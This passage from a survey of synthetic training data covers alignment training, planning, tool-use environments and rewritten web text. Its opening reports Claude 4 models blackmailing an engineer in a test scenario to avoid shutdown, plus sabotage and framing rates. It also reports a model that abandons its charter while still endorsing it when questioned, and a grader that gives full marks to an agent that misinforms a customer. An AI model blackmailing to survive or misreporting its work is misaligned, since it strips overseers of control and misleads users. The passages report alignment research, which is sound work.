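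Anthropic uses similar data to train its commercial models. It has published a much longer constitution for Claude. The company says Claude uses the document to make many kinds of synthetic data, including explanations of the constitution, conversations in which it applies, answers that follow it and rankings of possible answers.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give results. Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid a shutdown. At that time most of Anthropic's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, and the researchers concluded that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it blackmailed, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

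| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons given | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, so the data hardly resembles the test. To make the data, Claude wrote a scenario and a draft answer, then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewrite, the rate was 19 per cent.

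Training on scenarios close to the test also generalized less well than the newer methods. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed in the test. But in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the newer methods.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that the method would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

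The technique works for whatever values a developer picks, which again raises the question of who chooses them. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), for instance, adds synthetic documents about compassion to the training of a small Llama model.

In September 2026 Baines, Bostock and colleagues, in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when later training conflicts with earlier training. They invented a job in which a model chooses ships for trade routes, and wrote a charter of seven rules for it to follow. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 100 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the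 examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13 per cent.

The documents were also a weak substitute for examples. When the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the seven rules, the charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent. The gain shrank when the documents described those two rules without showing a model following them. In another model, the documents raised compliance with the charter by 34 points after fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, but by 8 after reinforcement learning on the same task.

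These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because the reinforcement learning in Anthropic's experiment rewarded the behaviour that the documents described. Baines and colleagues also used a much simpler training process than a commercial developer would. Even so, a developer could easily get 164 examples wrong in a large dataset, and talking to the model would not have revealed the damage, because the model that now chose profit still endorsed the charter about as often as before when asked about it.

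## Planning, from 2022

Whether an answer is honest or kind is a matter of judgment, but a program can check a plan exactly. Planning here means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can take it, and effects. If s is the set of facts that are true now, the set after action a is

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

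where del(a) contains the facts that the action makes false and add(a) those it makes true.

To make training data, a program generates random puzzles and a classical planner, such as the widely used Fast Downward, solves them by search. A validator, which for most researchers is VAL, then checks each plan by applying its actions one at a time, confirming that each action's preconditions are met and that the goal holds at the end. Finding a plan is much harder than checking one, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of objects.

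The standard test is Blocksworld, in which an arm moves one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. Suppose block 2 sits on block 3, block 4 sits on block 2, and block 1 is on the table. The goal is a single tower with the blocks in the order 3, 2, 1, 4 from the bottom. The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Take block 4 off block 2.
2. Put block 4 on the table.
3. Pick up block 1.
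4. Stack block 1 on block 2.
5. Pick up block 4.
6. Stack block 4 on block 1.

A developer can train a model on this finished plan or on the whole search that produced it. During the search, the planner might have put block 4 straight onto block 1, its final position in the goal. Block 1 can't move with block 4 on top, so the planner would have gone back and put block 4 on the table instead. A search trace includes the mistake and the backtracking, which the finished plan leaves out.

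### Training on finished plans

Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues (2022) built *Plansformer* by fine-tuning CodeT5, a model pretrained on program code, on plans from the Fast Downward planner. They generated 18,000 puzzles for each of four domains (sets of rules, such as Blocksworld) and held back a fifth for testing. The puzzles were small, with two to five blocks in Blocksworld and two to five disks in the Towers of Hanoi.

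The fine-tuned models produced valid plans for 90 per cent of the Blocksworld puzzles, 85 per cent of the Hanoi puzzles and 77 per cent of the puzzles in a delivery domain with drivers and trucks. Before fine-tuning, CodeT5 averaged 0.6 per cent. The models took well under a tenth of a second on average, compared with about ten seconds for the planner. But the planner was always right and was running in a slower mode that guarantees the shortest plan.

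The Blocksworld model could not produce valid plans in the other three domains, but its training made another domain easier to learn. After further fine-tuning on 2,000 examples from a new domain, it produced about half as many valid plans as a model trained on that domain's full set. With the full set of Hanoi examples, it reached 97 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the model trained on Hanoi alone.

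### Training on the search

In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on the search traces of A\*, a classical algorithm. A\* adds the cost of reaching each state to an estimate of the remaining cost, then explores the state with the lowest total. The researchers logged each time A\* added a state to its list of candidates or explored one, with both costs, followed by the finished plan.

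They tested the method on mazes and on Sokoban, a game in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The Sokoban puzzles had a 7-by-7 grid and two boxes. After the initial training, the model wrote 32 traces for each training puzzle. If the shortest of these was shorter than the original and ended in an optimal plan, it replaced the original, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the new set. This is close to the loop in STaR, except that it also selects for brevity. They called the result Searchformer. The table gives results on 200 unseen puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded:

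| Training data | Parameters | Solved | Solved with the shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished plans | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| A* traces and plans | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| The same, after three rounds of shortening | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Finished plans | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

When Searchformer found an optimal plan, its traces were on average 26.8 per cent shorter than those of A*, the planner whose traces it was trained on. It had therefore learned to search more selectively. It still needs more computation to run, because a neural network uses far more to write one step than A* uses to take it.

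Training on traces helped modestly in Sokoban, where models solved about eight more puzzles in 200 than models of the same size trained without them. The benefit was clearer in mazes, where models trained on traces did better with a tenth as many examples. But some Sokoban traces ran to almost 100,000 tokens, and the researchers dropped any over 10,000, which removed many of the hardest puzzles.

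In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) found a larger benefit in Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, players can make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 with (74 + 24) − (36 + 44). One search trace for this puzzle starts with 74 − 44 = 30 and lists five ways to continue. It then switches to another branch, even though one of the five left 30 and 12, whose difference is 18.

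The researchers wrote 12 simple search programs and collected 500,000 search traces from them, only 57 per cent of which reached the target. A 250-million-parameter model trained on these traces solved 51.27 per cent of new problems, while an identical model trained on 500,000 correct solutions solved 25.73 per cent. The first model's training data included failures, so it could try something else after a bad start, whereas the second was trained only on solutions that went right the first time.

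Fine-tuning the search model on its own successes with STaR added about 5 points, and a reinforcement learning method added about 6. The improved models also solved about 4 per cent of a set of 10,000 problems that none of the 12 programs could solve. This shows that the models were not just copying the programs, but the programs were deliberately weak. There are only about 1,150 ways to combine four numbers, so a program that tried them all would solve every solvable problem almost instantly.

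### Training on checked states

A finished plan omits the states between actions, so a model trained only on plans has to keep track of them itself. In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) trained models to write out the state before and after each action. They first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on correct and incorrect plans, with explanations of why each worked or failed. The model then wrote its own plans step by step, VAL checked each step, and they trained the model on the results. In one version, VAL reported only whether a step was valid. In another, it also reported the error, such as an unmet precondition.

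They tested the models on 100 puzzles in each of three domains. One was Mystery Blocksworld, which, as *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) explains, keeps the rules of Blocksworld but renames its objects and relations so that the words give no clues. The table shows the share of valid plans:

| Training of Llama-3-8B | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% | 11% |
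| Explained plans | 78% | 32% | 23% |
| Explained plans, then steps marked valid or invalid | 89% | 49% | 72% |
| Explained plans, then steps with reasons for failure | 94% | 64% | 79% |

Writing out the states does not always help. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on a planner's Blocksworld plans with and without the intermediate states. It reached the goal in 100 per cent of test puzzles without them and 92 per cent with them. In a simplified Logistics domain, models trained on randomly generated plans fell from 100 per cent to 5 per cent or less when they had to write out the states. Adding examples raised the average for models that wrote out states to 97 per cent, so the longer text apparently needed more training. Emami and colleagues gave their models no feedback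 from a validator, which may be why their results were much less favourable than those of Verma and colleagues.

### Practice in simulated worlds

In games and robotics, agents can get planning experience in a simulator. Liu and colleagues describe Inner Monologue, in which written feedback from a simulated environment helped robots complete more instructions in both simulated and real settings. They also describe Voyager, whose GPT-4 agents learned skills faster in Minecraft with such feedback. But programmers had to build these simulators, and nobody has written down the rules needed to simulate most real situations.

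Alternatively, a system can learn the simulator too. Google DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves and planned with those predictions in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. A language model that writes out the state after each action is also a learned simulator, and its errors are easy to count when the true rules are known. Emami and colleagues found at least one wrongly predicted state in about 0 to 15 per cent of plans in Blocksworld and 1 to 29 per cent in Logistics, depending on the training data. The Countdown model, which also had to work out the result of every step, made about two arithmetic errors per trace.

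Small errors add up over a long plan. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) uses Blocksworld puzzles with up to 12 blocks and plans of up to 39 actions. A simulator that predicts each state correctly 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 39 actions right only 68 per cent of the time (0.99³⁹). An agent that practises in such a simulator can learn plans that work only there. A validator with the true rules would catch these plans, but developers train simulators mainly when they do not have those rules.

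### New names, larger puzzles and new rules

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, is the best-known sceptic about planning by language models. He and his colleagues argue that the models reproduce patterns from their training text without reasoning about the effects of actions. If so, a model should fail when a puzzle has unfamiliar names or more objects than it saw in training. In 2022 the group published a set of planning problems on which GPT-3 almost always failed. In 2024 they proposed that language models should suggest plans and external programs should check them.

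Models trained on planner-generated data score lower when the terms in a puzzle are renamed. Verma and colleagues' best Llama model scored 94 per cent on Blocksworld but 64 per cent on the same kind of puzzle with different words. Plansformer's score fell from 90 to 66 per cent on the sceptics' own problems, which used different names for the blocks, although GPT-3 scored only 0.6 per cent on them.

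Larger puzzles hurt more. Emami and colleagues trained on puzzles with three to five blocks and tested on up to ten. They compared a planner's optimal plans with random walks, in which a program makes legal moves at random and declares the final state to be the goal, so that no planner is needed. They also tried random walks that never return to an earlier state. The table shows how often each model reached the goal, averaged over three training runs:

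| Training data | 3–5 blocks | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal plans | 100% | 59% | 31% | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| Random walks without repeated states | 99% | 53% | 28% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Random walks | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The runs varied widely (the 59 per cent has a standard deviation of 27 points), but the decline is clear. The models still contained information about which moves were legal, but often failed to use it. Emami and colleagues showed this by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, which could still tell legal from illegal moves in the larger puzzles.

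Changing the rules hurt performance even more. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on planner-made examples from ten domains. The dataset had 40,000 examples, including those kept for validation. The model produced valid plans for 82.9 per cent of new puzzles in those domains, but for none of 500 puzzles in two other domains. There, it mostly made legal moves but looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. Reinforcement learning with VAL's result as the reward did not help in the two unfamiliar domains either.

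Belcamino and colleagues also found that superficial changes of format lowered scores. When they removed the parentheses and step numbers from the training plans, the average score in the familiar domains fell to 72.2 per cent, and the Blocksworld score fell from 90 to 4. The Blocksworld drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score of the model trained on the unaltered plans also went from 96 to 50 and back to 90 over three passes through the data. Ten domains may also be too few for a small model to learn planning in general.

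The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from much larger models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested general-purpose models on 360 new tasks based on the most recent International Planning Competition and checked every plan with a validator. In the paper's latest version, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 245 tasks, the best classical planner 234 and GPT-3.5 none. When all meaningful names are removed from the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro does worse but remains competitive with the best planners. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) cites an earlier finding that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched LAMA, another strong planner, on standard benchmarks.

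The best language models can now plan, though small models trained on a few domains still mostly cannot. Even the best models do worse after renaming, which shows that they get some help from the words, whereas a classical planner treats every name as an arbitrary symbol. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) keeps meaningful names in its tests, on the grounds that obscuring them would measure symbol manipulation instead of planning in natural language. That is reasonable for judging an assistant that will book trips or schedule deliveries, since real tasks come with meaningful names. But such tests cannot show whether a model has learned the rules or is relying on what the words suggest.

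It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to synthetic plans, because Corrêa and colleagues compare finished commercial models, which may have trained on planner output, on checked reasoning in mathematics and code, or simply on more of everything. Kambhampati's advice to check plans with an external program still makes sense, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on nearly a third of the tasks and a validator can reject a bad plan with almost no computation.

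## Tool use, from 2023

When an assistant looks up an order or books a flight, it sends a request to someone else's software, which may return an error, a thousand results or an outdated price. A model has to learn which tool to call, what to put in the request and how to react to the reply. People have recorded few examples of this, so developers generate them. Their main choice is whether the model's calls are answered by the real service, a language model that imitates it, or a program written for the purpose.

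### Keeping the calls that help

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-J, the model used in STaR, a few examples of how to call a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. GPT-J then inserted possible calls into ordinary web text, and a program ran them. The researchers kept a call if its result made the next few words easier to predict.

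Take the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." GPT-J might propose dividing 400 by 1400 just before "29%", and the calculator returns 0.29. The loss L is the weighted sum of −log p over the next five tokens, where p is the probability GPT-J gives each one. The weights fall from 1/3 for the first token to 1/15 for the fifth. The score of the call is

min(L without the call, L with the call but no result) − L with the call and its result

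Suppose GPT-J gives "29" a probability of 0.05 without the call, 0.10 with the call but no result, and 0.80 with the result. If the other tokens are unaffected, the score is ⅓ · ln(0.80/0.10), or about 0.69. The comparison uses 0.10 instead of 0.05 so that the score excludes any help from the wording of the call itself.

This call would pass a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 1.0. Good calls are rare, so the threshold matters. From more than a million documents, the researchers got 3,680 calculator examples at a threshold of 0.5, 994 at 1.0 and 138 at 2.0.

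Whether a tool call makes the following text easier to predict is only a rough sign of its usefulness. On a page about a "fast train to success", the Wikipedia search returned an irrelevant passage about a rock song, which scored 0.92. A calendar call that gave an April date just before the words "Easter Egg Hunt" scored only 0.33, so a threshold of 0.5 would discard it while keeping the passage about the song.

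Fine-tuning on the selected calls still worked well for arithmetic. GPT-J's score on ASDiv, a set of word problems, rose from 7.5 to 40.4 per cent, while GPT-3, about 25 times larger, scored 14.0. With calls switched off, the fine-tuned model scored 14.8, so most of the gain came from using the calculator. Search helped less, raising the score on one set of factual questions from 18.5 to 26.3. This was still below GPT-3's 29.0, partly because the model could not rephrase a query that returned poor results. It also never learned to pass one tool's result to another, because GPT-J had generated each call separately and so the training data contained no examples of this.

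### Half a million calls to live services

In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) generated whole tasks that needed several tool calls. They collected 53,190 APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another) from the online marketplace RapidAPI and kept the 16,464 that worked reliably. ChatGPT read the documentation for a few related APIs at a time and wrote nearly 200,000 requests that would need them. It then tried to fulfil the requests by calling the real services.

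If ChatGPT got stuck, it could return to an earlier point and try a different approach. In a preliminary test, it succeeded 63.8 per cent of the time with this method, compared with 44.5 per cent when it repeatedly started afresh at the same cost. The researchers made 469,585 real calls and kept 126,486 successful solutions.

They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on these solutions. With the same search procedure, the fine-tuned model fulfilled 66.7 per cent of test requests, against 64.8 for ChatGPT and 71.1 for GPT-4. On requests for a single tool, it did no worse with tools from categories missing from its training data (62.0 per cent) than with tools it had trained on (57.0). ChatGPT judged success in these tests, but it agreed with human judges 87.1 per cent of the time. When the models could not backtrack, the fine-tuned model fulfilled 29.0 per cent of requests and ChatGPT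 40.2, so the fine-tuned model relied more heavily on backtracking.

Live services give real replies, including errors, and developers have continued to use them. *TOUCAN* (2025) contains 1.5 million trajectories recorded on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as a standard for connecting models to tools.

Reinforcement learning makes this approach much harder because it needs far more calls. *EnvSched* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses 512 attempts per training step for 200 steps, or 102,400 in total. At ten calls each, that is about a million calls for one training run, more than twice the total for ToolLLM. Providers charge for access and limit requests, and slow replies delay training. A real shop also can't restore a cancelled order so that the model can try seven more times from the same starting point.

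### Models as users and tools

A language model can simulate a tool from its description alone. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to train agents. One model invents a task and a few tools for it, then another simulates both the user and the tools while the agent being trained works on the task.

In one example from Lyu and colleagues, the user asks the agent to find out why a shop's checkout page keeps failing. The user knows that the shop has just installed a new version of the software, but mentions this only if asked. Lyu and colleagues hide such details because a request that lists every step leads to nearly identical attempts, which are of little use for reinforcement learning. They score each attempt with a rubric that covers the necessary steps and questions, and give it zero if the agent does something forbidden, such as rebooting the system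 during a database repair.

The method produced 15,096 tasks cheaply, using about 25,000 tokens for each on open models that the researchers ran themselves. They added 4,000 mathematics and search problems because the technical report of Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had stressed that agents need strong reasoning. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), an unrelated family of open models, chose imitated tools because live MCP servers were unstable at scale and limited the number of requests. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), simulated conversations alone, without dedicated reinforcement learning, raised a model's score to 60 points on τ²-Bench, a test of customer service.

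Simulated tools can be quite accurate. In *SynthTools* (2025), a simulator gave the same reply as a programmed tool in 151 of 161 calls, and most mismatches arose because the two ran their checks in a different order, such as checking the password before the arguments. But those tools behaved in simple, fixed ways. *GTM* (2025) describes a simulator that could replace a real search service but could not fully replace a document retrieval system or a program that tests code for graphics chips.

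The usual failure is inconsistency. If the simulator reports three lamps in stock and later reports none, the agent may fail even if it acted correctly. Lyu and colleagues store every call with its reply and reuse the reply when the agent makes an equivalent call. This works for facts that stay fixed, but it could go wrong when they change. After the agent buys a lamp, the same stock query should return a different number. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes grading simulated replies against real ones, requiring exact agreement on facts and allowing some leeway on live figures. This grading requires access to the real tool, at least for a sample of calls.

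### Building a returns desk

An environment built as a program with a database keeps a record of earlier changes, such as which items have been sold. *Agent World Model* (2026) divides such an environment into three parts: a database that holds the current state, an interface through which the agent reads and changes it, and a verifier that scores the result. Language models write all three parts, which then run as ordinary code during training.

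Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, describe a procedure that could produce a shop's returns desk as follows.

1. **Rules and tools.** A model plans tables of customers, orders, returns and refunds. It also writes the shop's rules: customers may return goods within 30 days of delivery, clearance goods are excluded, and refunds go to the original card. It then writes Python functions for finding a customer by email, viewing an order, creating a return and issuing a refund. Song and colleagues' environments have about 19 tools on average.
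2. **Testing.** One model calls the tools, sometimes with deliberate mistakes such as returning an item from an order that doesn't exist. Another reads the code, the reply and the change in the database, and judges whether the tool behaved correctly. After 100 such calls, the pipeline discards any environment that scores below 0.85.
3. **Starting state.** A model fills the database. Ana's order, delivered 12 days ago, contains a $40 kettle and a $25 clearance lamp.
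4. **Task.** A model writes a task that suits this database. Ana wants to return both items, but will settle for the kettle if the shop refuses the lamp.
5. **Simulated user.** A language model plays Ana. She opens with "I'd like to send back some things I bought" and gives her email address only when the agent asks for it.
6. **Final check.** A model writes short functions that inspect the database at the end. The kettle should have a return, Ana's card should have a $40 refund for it, and the lamp should have no return.

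The reward is the share of checks that pass. An agent that also wrongly accepts the lamp return gets 2/3. An agent that does nothing gets 1/3, because the check that the lamp has no return still passes. An agent that updates the database correctly but tells Ana that her lamp refund is on its way gets full marks, because the checks cover only the database records.

Song and colleagues check the final state because there are often several good ways to complete a task. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also compares the agent's calls with a reference solution, ignoring arguments that do not matter. In the paper's tests, giving the two checks equal weight worked better than using either alone. Comparing the calls catches an agent that reaches the right state by a bad route, but it can also penalise a good route that differs from the reference solution.

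They also build tasks in the opposite order, choosing the tools first and then writing a request that needs them. For example, booking a hotel requires an internal hotel number that no customer would know, so the program first adds the tool that lists hotels. A model then makes the request vaguer, as a real customer's might be. In a trial with 250 trajectories per version, the vaguer requests raised scores by 0.4 to 1 point, though the difference may be due to chance.

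These environments are fast, and developers can reset them at will, but they contain only the problems their generators included. They can also contain errors. An environment can pass Song and colleagues' test with up to 15 of its 100 calls judged faulty, and the judge is a language model. Song and colleagues defend the final checks by showing that stronger models score higher on them, but that would still be true if a minority of the checks were broken. Yang and colleagues replay suspicious actions that earned a reward and remove the tasks where the suspicion proves correct.

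Producing many environments is no longer difficult. Song and colleagues made 191, with about 7,000 scenarios. *ToolVerse* (Zhou, Yue and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt about 422 real MCP toolsets as programs with their own databases and kept only those that passed their unit tests. *AgentOmnia* (2026), from Huawei's cloud division, reports 5,018 environments, 255,375 tools and 52,361 tasks. The average score of its 30-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks, one of them Huawei's own, rose from 22.86 to 41.69 per cent.

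Adding environments does not always add much variety. Xu and colleagues trained on 50, 75 and 85 environments and found a smaller gain from 75 to 85 than from 50 to 75. They suggest that the later environments overlapped with earlier ones, though the second step also added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first. *BehaviorPilot* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such overlap. Finding a passenger's number before looking up a booking exercises the same skill as finding a customer's number before looking up an order, even though the tasks belong to different industries.

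### OpenThoughts-Agent

Most of these projects test a complete pipeline, so it is hard to tell which decisions mattered. In June 2026 the OpenThoughts-Agent project published over 100 controlled experiments on this question. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, usually generated 10,000 trajectories for each option, fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on them, and tested it on three benchmarks. One consisted of repository bugs and the other two of tasks on a computer's command line. The table gives average scores for some of the options:

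| Decision | Best-ranked option | A lower-ranked option |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | SWE-smith's manufactured bugs: 18.8% | AgentTuning-OS, last of 95 sources: 2.0% |
| Number of sources | Best four: 18.2% | Best one: 16.7% |
| Rewriting the tasks | None: 15.6% | Making them harder: 12.3% |
| Choosing among tasks | Those GPT-5 answered at greatest length: 17.4% | Random: 14.1% |
| Teacher | GLM-4.7: 18.2% | GPT-5.3-Codex: 11.9% |
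| Filtering trajectories | At least five turns: 19.9% | No trajectories with subagents: 17.1% |

The source of the tasks mattered most. The four best sources were two sets of repository issues, one of them SWE-smith, and two collections of questions people had asked online, one about everyday computer problems and the other about Tezos, a cryptocurrency. The repository issues helped most with fixing bugs, and the everyday computer questions helped most with using the command line, so a mixture beat the best single source.

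Surprisingly, GPT-5.3-Codex was the worst teacher of the five candidates, although it performed best on these benchmarks itself. This may be because a very capable model solves a task in few visible steps, while longer trajectories made better training data in the other tests. Longer trajectories were still better when the researchers trained on equal numbers of tokens. They did not test whether length explains the difference between teachers.

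The findings on diversity depend on scale. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 trajectories averaged 34.7 per cent with four sources, 36.9 with eight and 31.4 with sixteen. Raoof and colleagues considered the gain from eight too uncertain to rely on and kept four. The decline at sixteen suggests that the harm from weaker sources can outweigh the benefit of their variety.

Recording more attempts at the same tasks also stopped helping, and scores levelled off between about 32,000 and 100,000 trajectories. The Tezos source had only 997 distinct questions. Scores kept rising when a model reworded these into more than 21,000 versions, although rewording had not helped at 10,000 trajectories. New wording may become useful only once the model has seen the same question many times. The researchers also changed how they selected tasks in the larger experiment, so rewording may not explain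 all of the improvement.

Their final 32-billion-parameter model averaged 44.8 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with 40.9 for Nemotron-Terminal-32B, the best earlier model trained on open data from the same Qwen generation. It used 100,000 training examples, while Nemotron-Terminal-32B used 264,000. The new model was 12 points ahead on SWE-bench Verified and 17 ahead on a test of function calling, but 15 points behind on a healthcare benchmark.

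The best tasks for imitation were not the best for reinforcement learning. In a comparison of eight task sources using the 8-billion-parameter model, short programming problems with automatic tests came first and SWE-smith sixth. The short problems did not require searching a repository or editing several files, yet training on them raised the model's score on repository bugs from 23.7 to 35.7 per cent. The model had learned to look briefly, make a change and submit it instead of searching in long loops.

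### From simulated tools to real ones

*MCP-Atlas* (2026) is a rare direct test of whether practice on synthetic tools helps with real ones, because it uses working MCP servers. An LLM judge checks the model's answer against a list of facts that it should contain, and the model passes a task if it covers at least 75 per cent of them. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on this test and on τ²-Bench before and after training on three sets of coded environments:

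| Training | Environments | Training examples | MCP-Atlas | τ² retail | τ² airline | τ² telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.2% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 21.9% |
| Agent World Model | 526 | 3,315 | 6.2% | 29.8% | 30.0% | 25.4% |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 9.6% | 49.1% | 38.0% | 15.8% |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 13.8% | 43.9% | 44.0% | 13.2% |

All three sets improved performance on real servers, and EnvFactory's more than doubled it. EnvFactory based its tools on documentation for real services, which could explain its lead, but it tied with EnvScaler when used with a 4-billion-parameter model. The best 8-billion-parameter model still failed 86 per cent of the tasks.

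On telecom tasks, by contrast, the two sets that helped most on real servers lowered the score. Huang and colleagues also found that the EnvScaler model scored lower on telecom than the original Qwen3-8B, at 16.2 against 20.8 per cent. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen EnvScaler tasks, its scores rose by 5 to 6 points on two benchmarks but fell from 58.7 to 55.3 on a third, ACEBench. The ACEBench score returned to 58.7 when they instead chose tasks on which the model's attempts had mixed results and spread them over more environments.

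Synthetic environments do not have to cause such losses. Huang and colleagues listed 100 behaviours, such as recovering from an error or carrying a value from one call to the next, and tested the model on each. They then generated new tasks for each behaviour in proportion to how often the model failed at it, so a behaviour with a 60 per cent failure rate got three times as many tasks as one with a 20 per cent rate. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 43.9 per cent on telecom and outscored the original Qwen3-8B on every part of the three benchmarks.

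Their comparison of older models also includes Simulator-8B, which was trained with tools imitated by a language model. It scored 38.5 per cent on τ²-Bench, against 30.0 for the original Qwen3-8B, but only 5.3 on a test of function calls over several turns, against 41.9. TOUCAN's model, trained on live servers, did worse than Qwen3-8B on all three benchmarks. It has 7 billion parameters and a different base model, so this result does not show that live data is inferior. None of these studies trained the same model on the same tasks with each of live, imitated and coded tools, which would be the fairest comparison.

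Several of these benchmarks are simulations. Lyu and colleagues describe their results as strong real-world performance, but their main tests, τ²-Bench and the function-calling test, use artificial customers, databases or services. Moving from one simulator to another does test generalisation, but it is easier than moving to a company's actual systems. MCP-Atlas uses real servers but scores the facts in a written answer, so a model could do well on it without showing that it can safely change a customer's order.

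## Textbooks and rewritten web pages, from 2023

Tool-use datasets contain at most a few million examples, while pretraining takes trillions of tokens. Before 2023, developers got nearly all of those tokens from text people had written. From 2023, some had models write new stories and textbooks from prompts, while others had models rewrite existing web pages. Rewriting is now more common, largely because it is cheaper and the facts can come from the page instead of the model's memory.

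### Stories and textbooks

For TinyStories (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft had GPT-4 write simple stories, then trained small models from scratch on them. To keep the stories from being too similar, they varied the vocabulary and story features from prompt to prompt. According to *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025), the approach went against the trend toward larger models and more web data.

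Microsoft trained its phi models on generated textbooks, starting in 2023 with phi-1, a small coding model. According to *It's All Training*, its successor, phi-1.5, matched the scores of much larger models with 1.3 billion parameters. Later phi models again included selected web pages in their training data. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, then openly reproduced the method with Cosmopedia, a dataset of over 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories generated by the open model Mixtral.

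*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared generated textbooks with rewritten web pages. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model produced both, taking the textbook topics from web pages. Models trained only on the textbooks had notably higher validation loss than models trained on ordinary web text, while those trained only on rewritten pages did about as well as the web-trained models. Mixing either kind of synthetic data with web text worked better than using it alone.

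New text can still add things that are rare on the web. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, looked at nine grammatical patterns on which a 124-million-parameter model did worse than guessing. One concerns where "only" must appear for "ever" to be grammatical, as in "Only the students Ann taught ever complained" but not "The students only Ann taught ever complained". They replaced 1 per cent of the training text with generated documents that contained about 3,000 examples of one pattern. Accuracy on the "only" pattern rose from 20.9 to 69.4 per cent, and accuracy also rose on seven of the other eight. The same amount of untargeted synthetic text had no such effect.

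### Rewriting the web

In 2024 Pratyush Maini and others proposed WRAP, in which a fairly small model rephrases web pages, for example in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. A developer then trains on both the originals and the rewrites. According to Maini, Dorna and colleagues, WRAP made pretraining more than three times as fast. NVIDIA applied the method at a scale of about two trillion tokens with Nemotron-CC. It prompted models to paraphrase lower-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia, and to turn better pages into varied questions and answers or present their key facts in textbook style.

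Maini later worked at DatologyAI on BeyondWeb, which combines several kinds of rewriting. An 8-billion-parameter model whose training text was 40 per cent synthetic averaged 63.7 per cent on 14 benchmarks when the synthetic text came from BeyondWeb, 61.1 when it came from the best synthetic part of Nemotron-CC, and 58.6 when it came from Cosmopedia. A model trained only on ordinary web text scored 56.6. DatologyAI sells data curation, and its comparison does not isolate the effect of rewriting, because BeyondWeb started from pages that the company had selected for quality.

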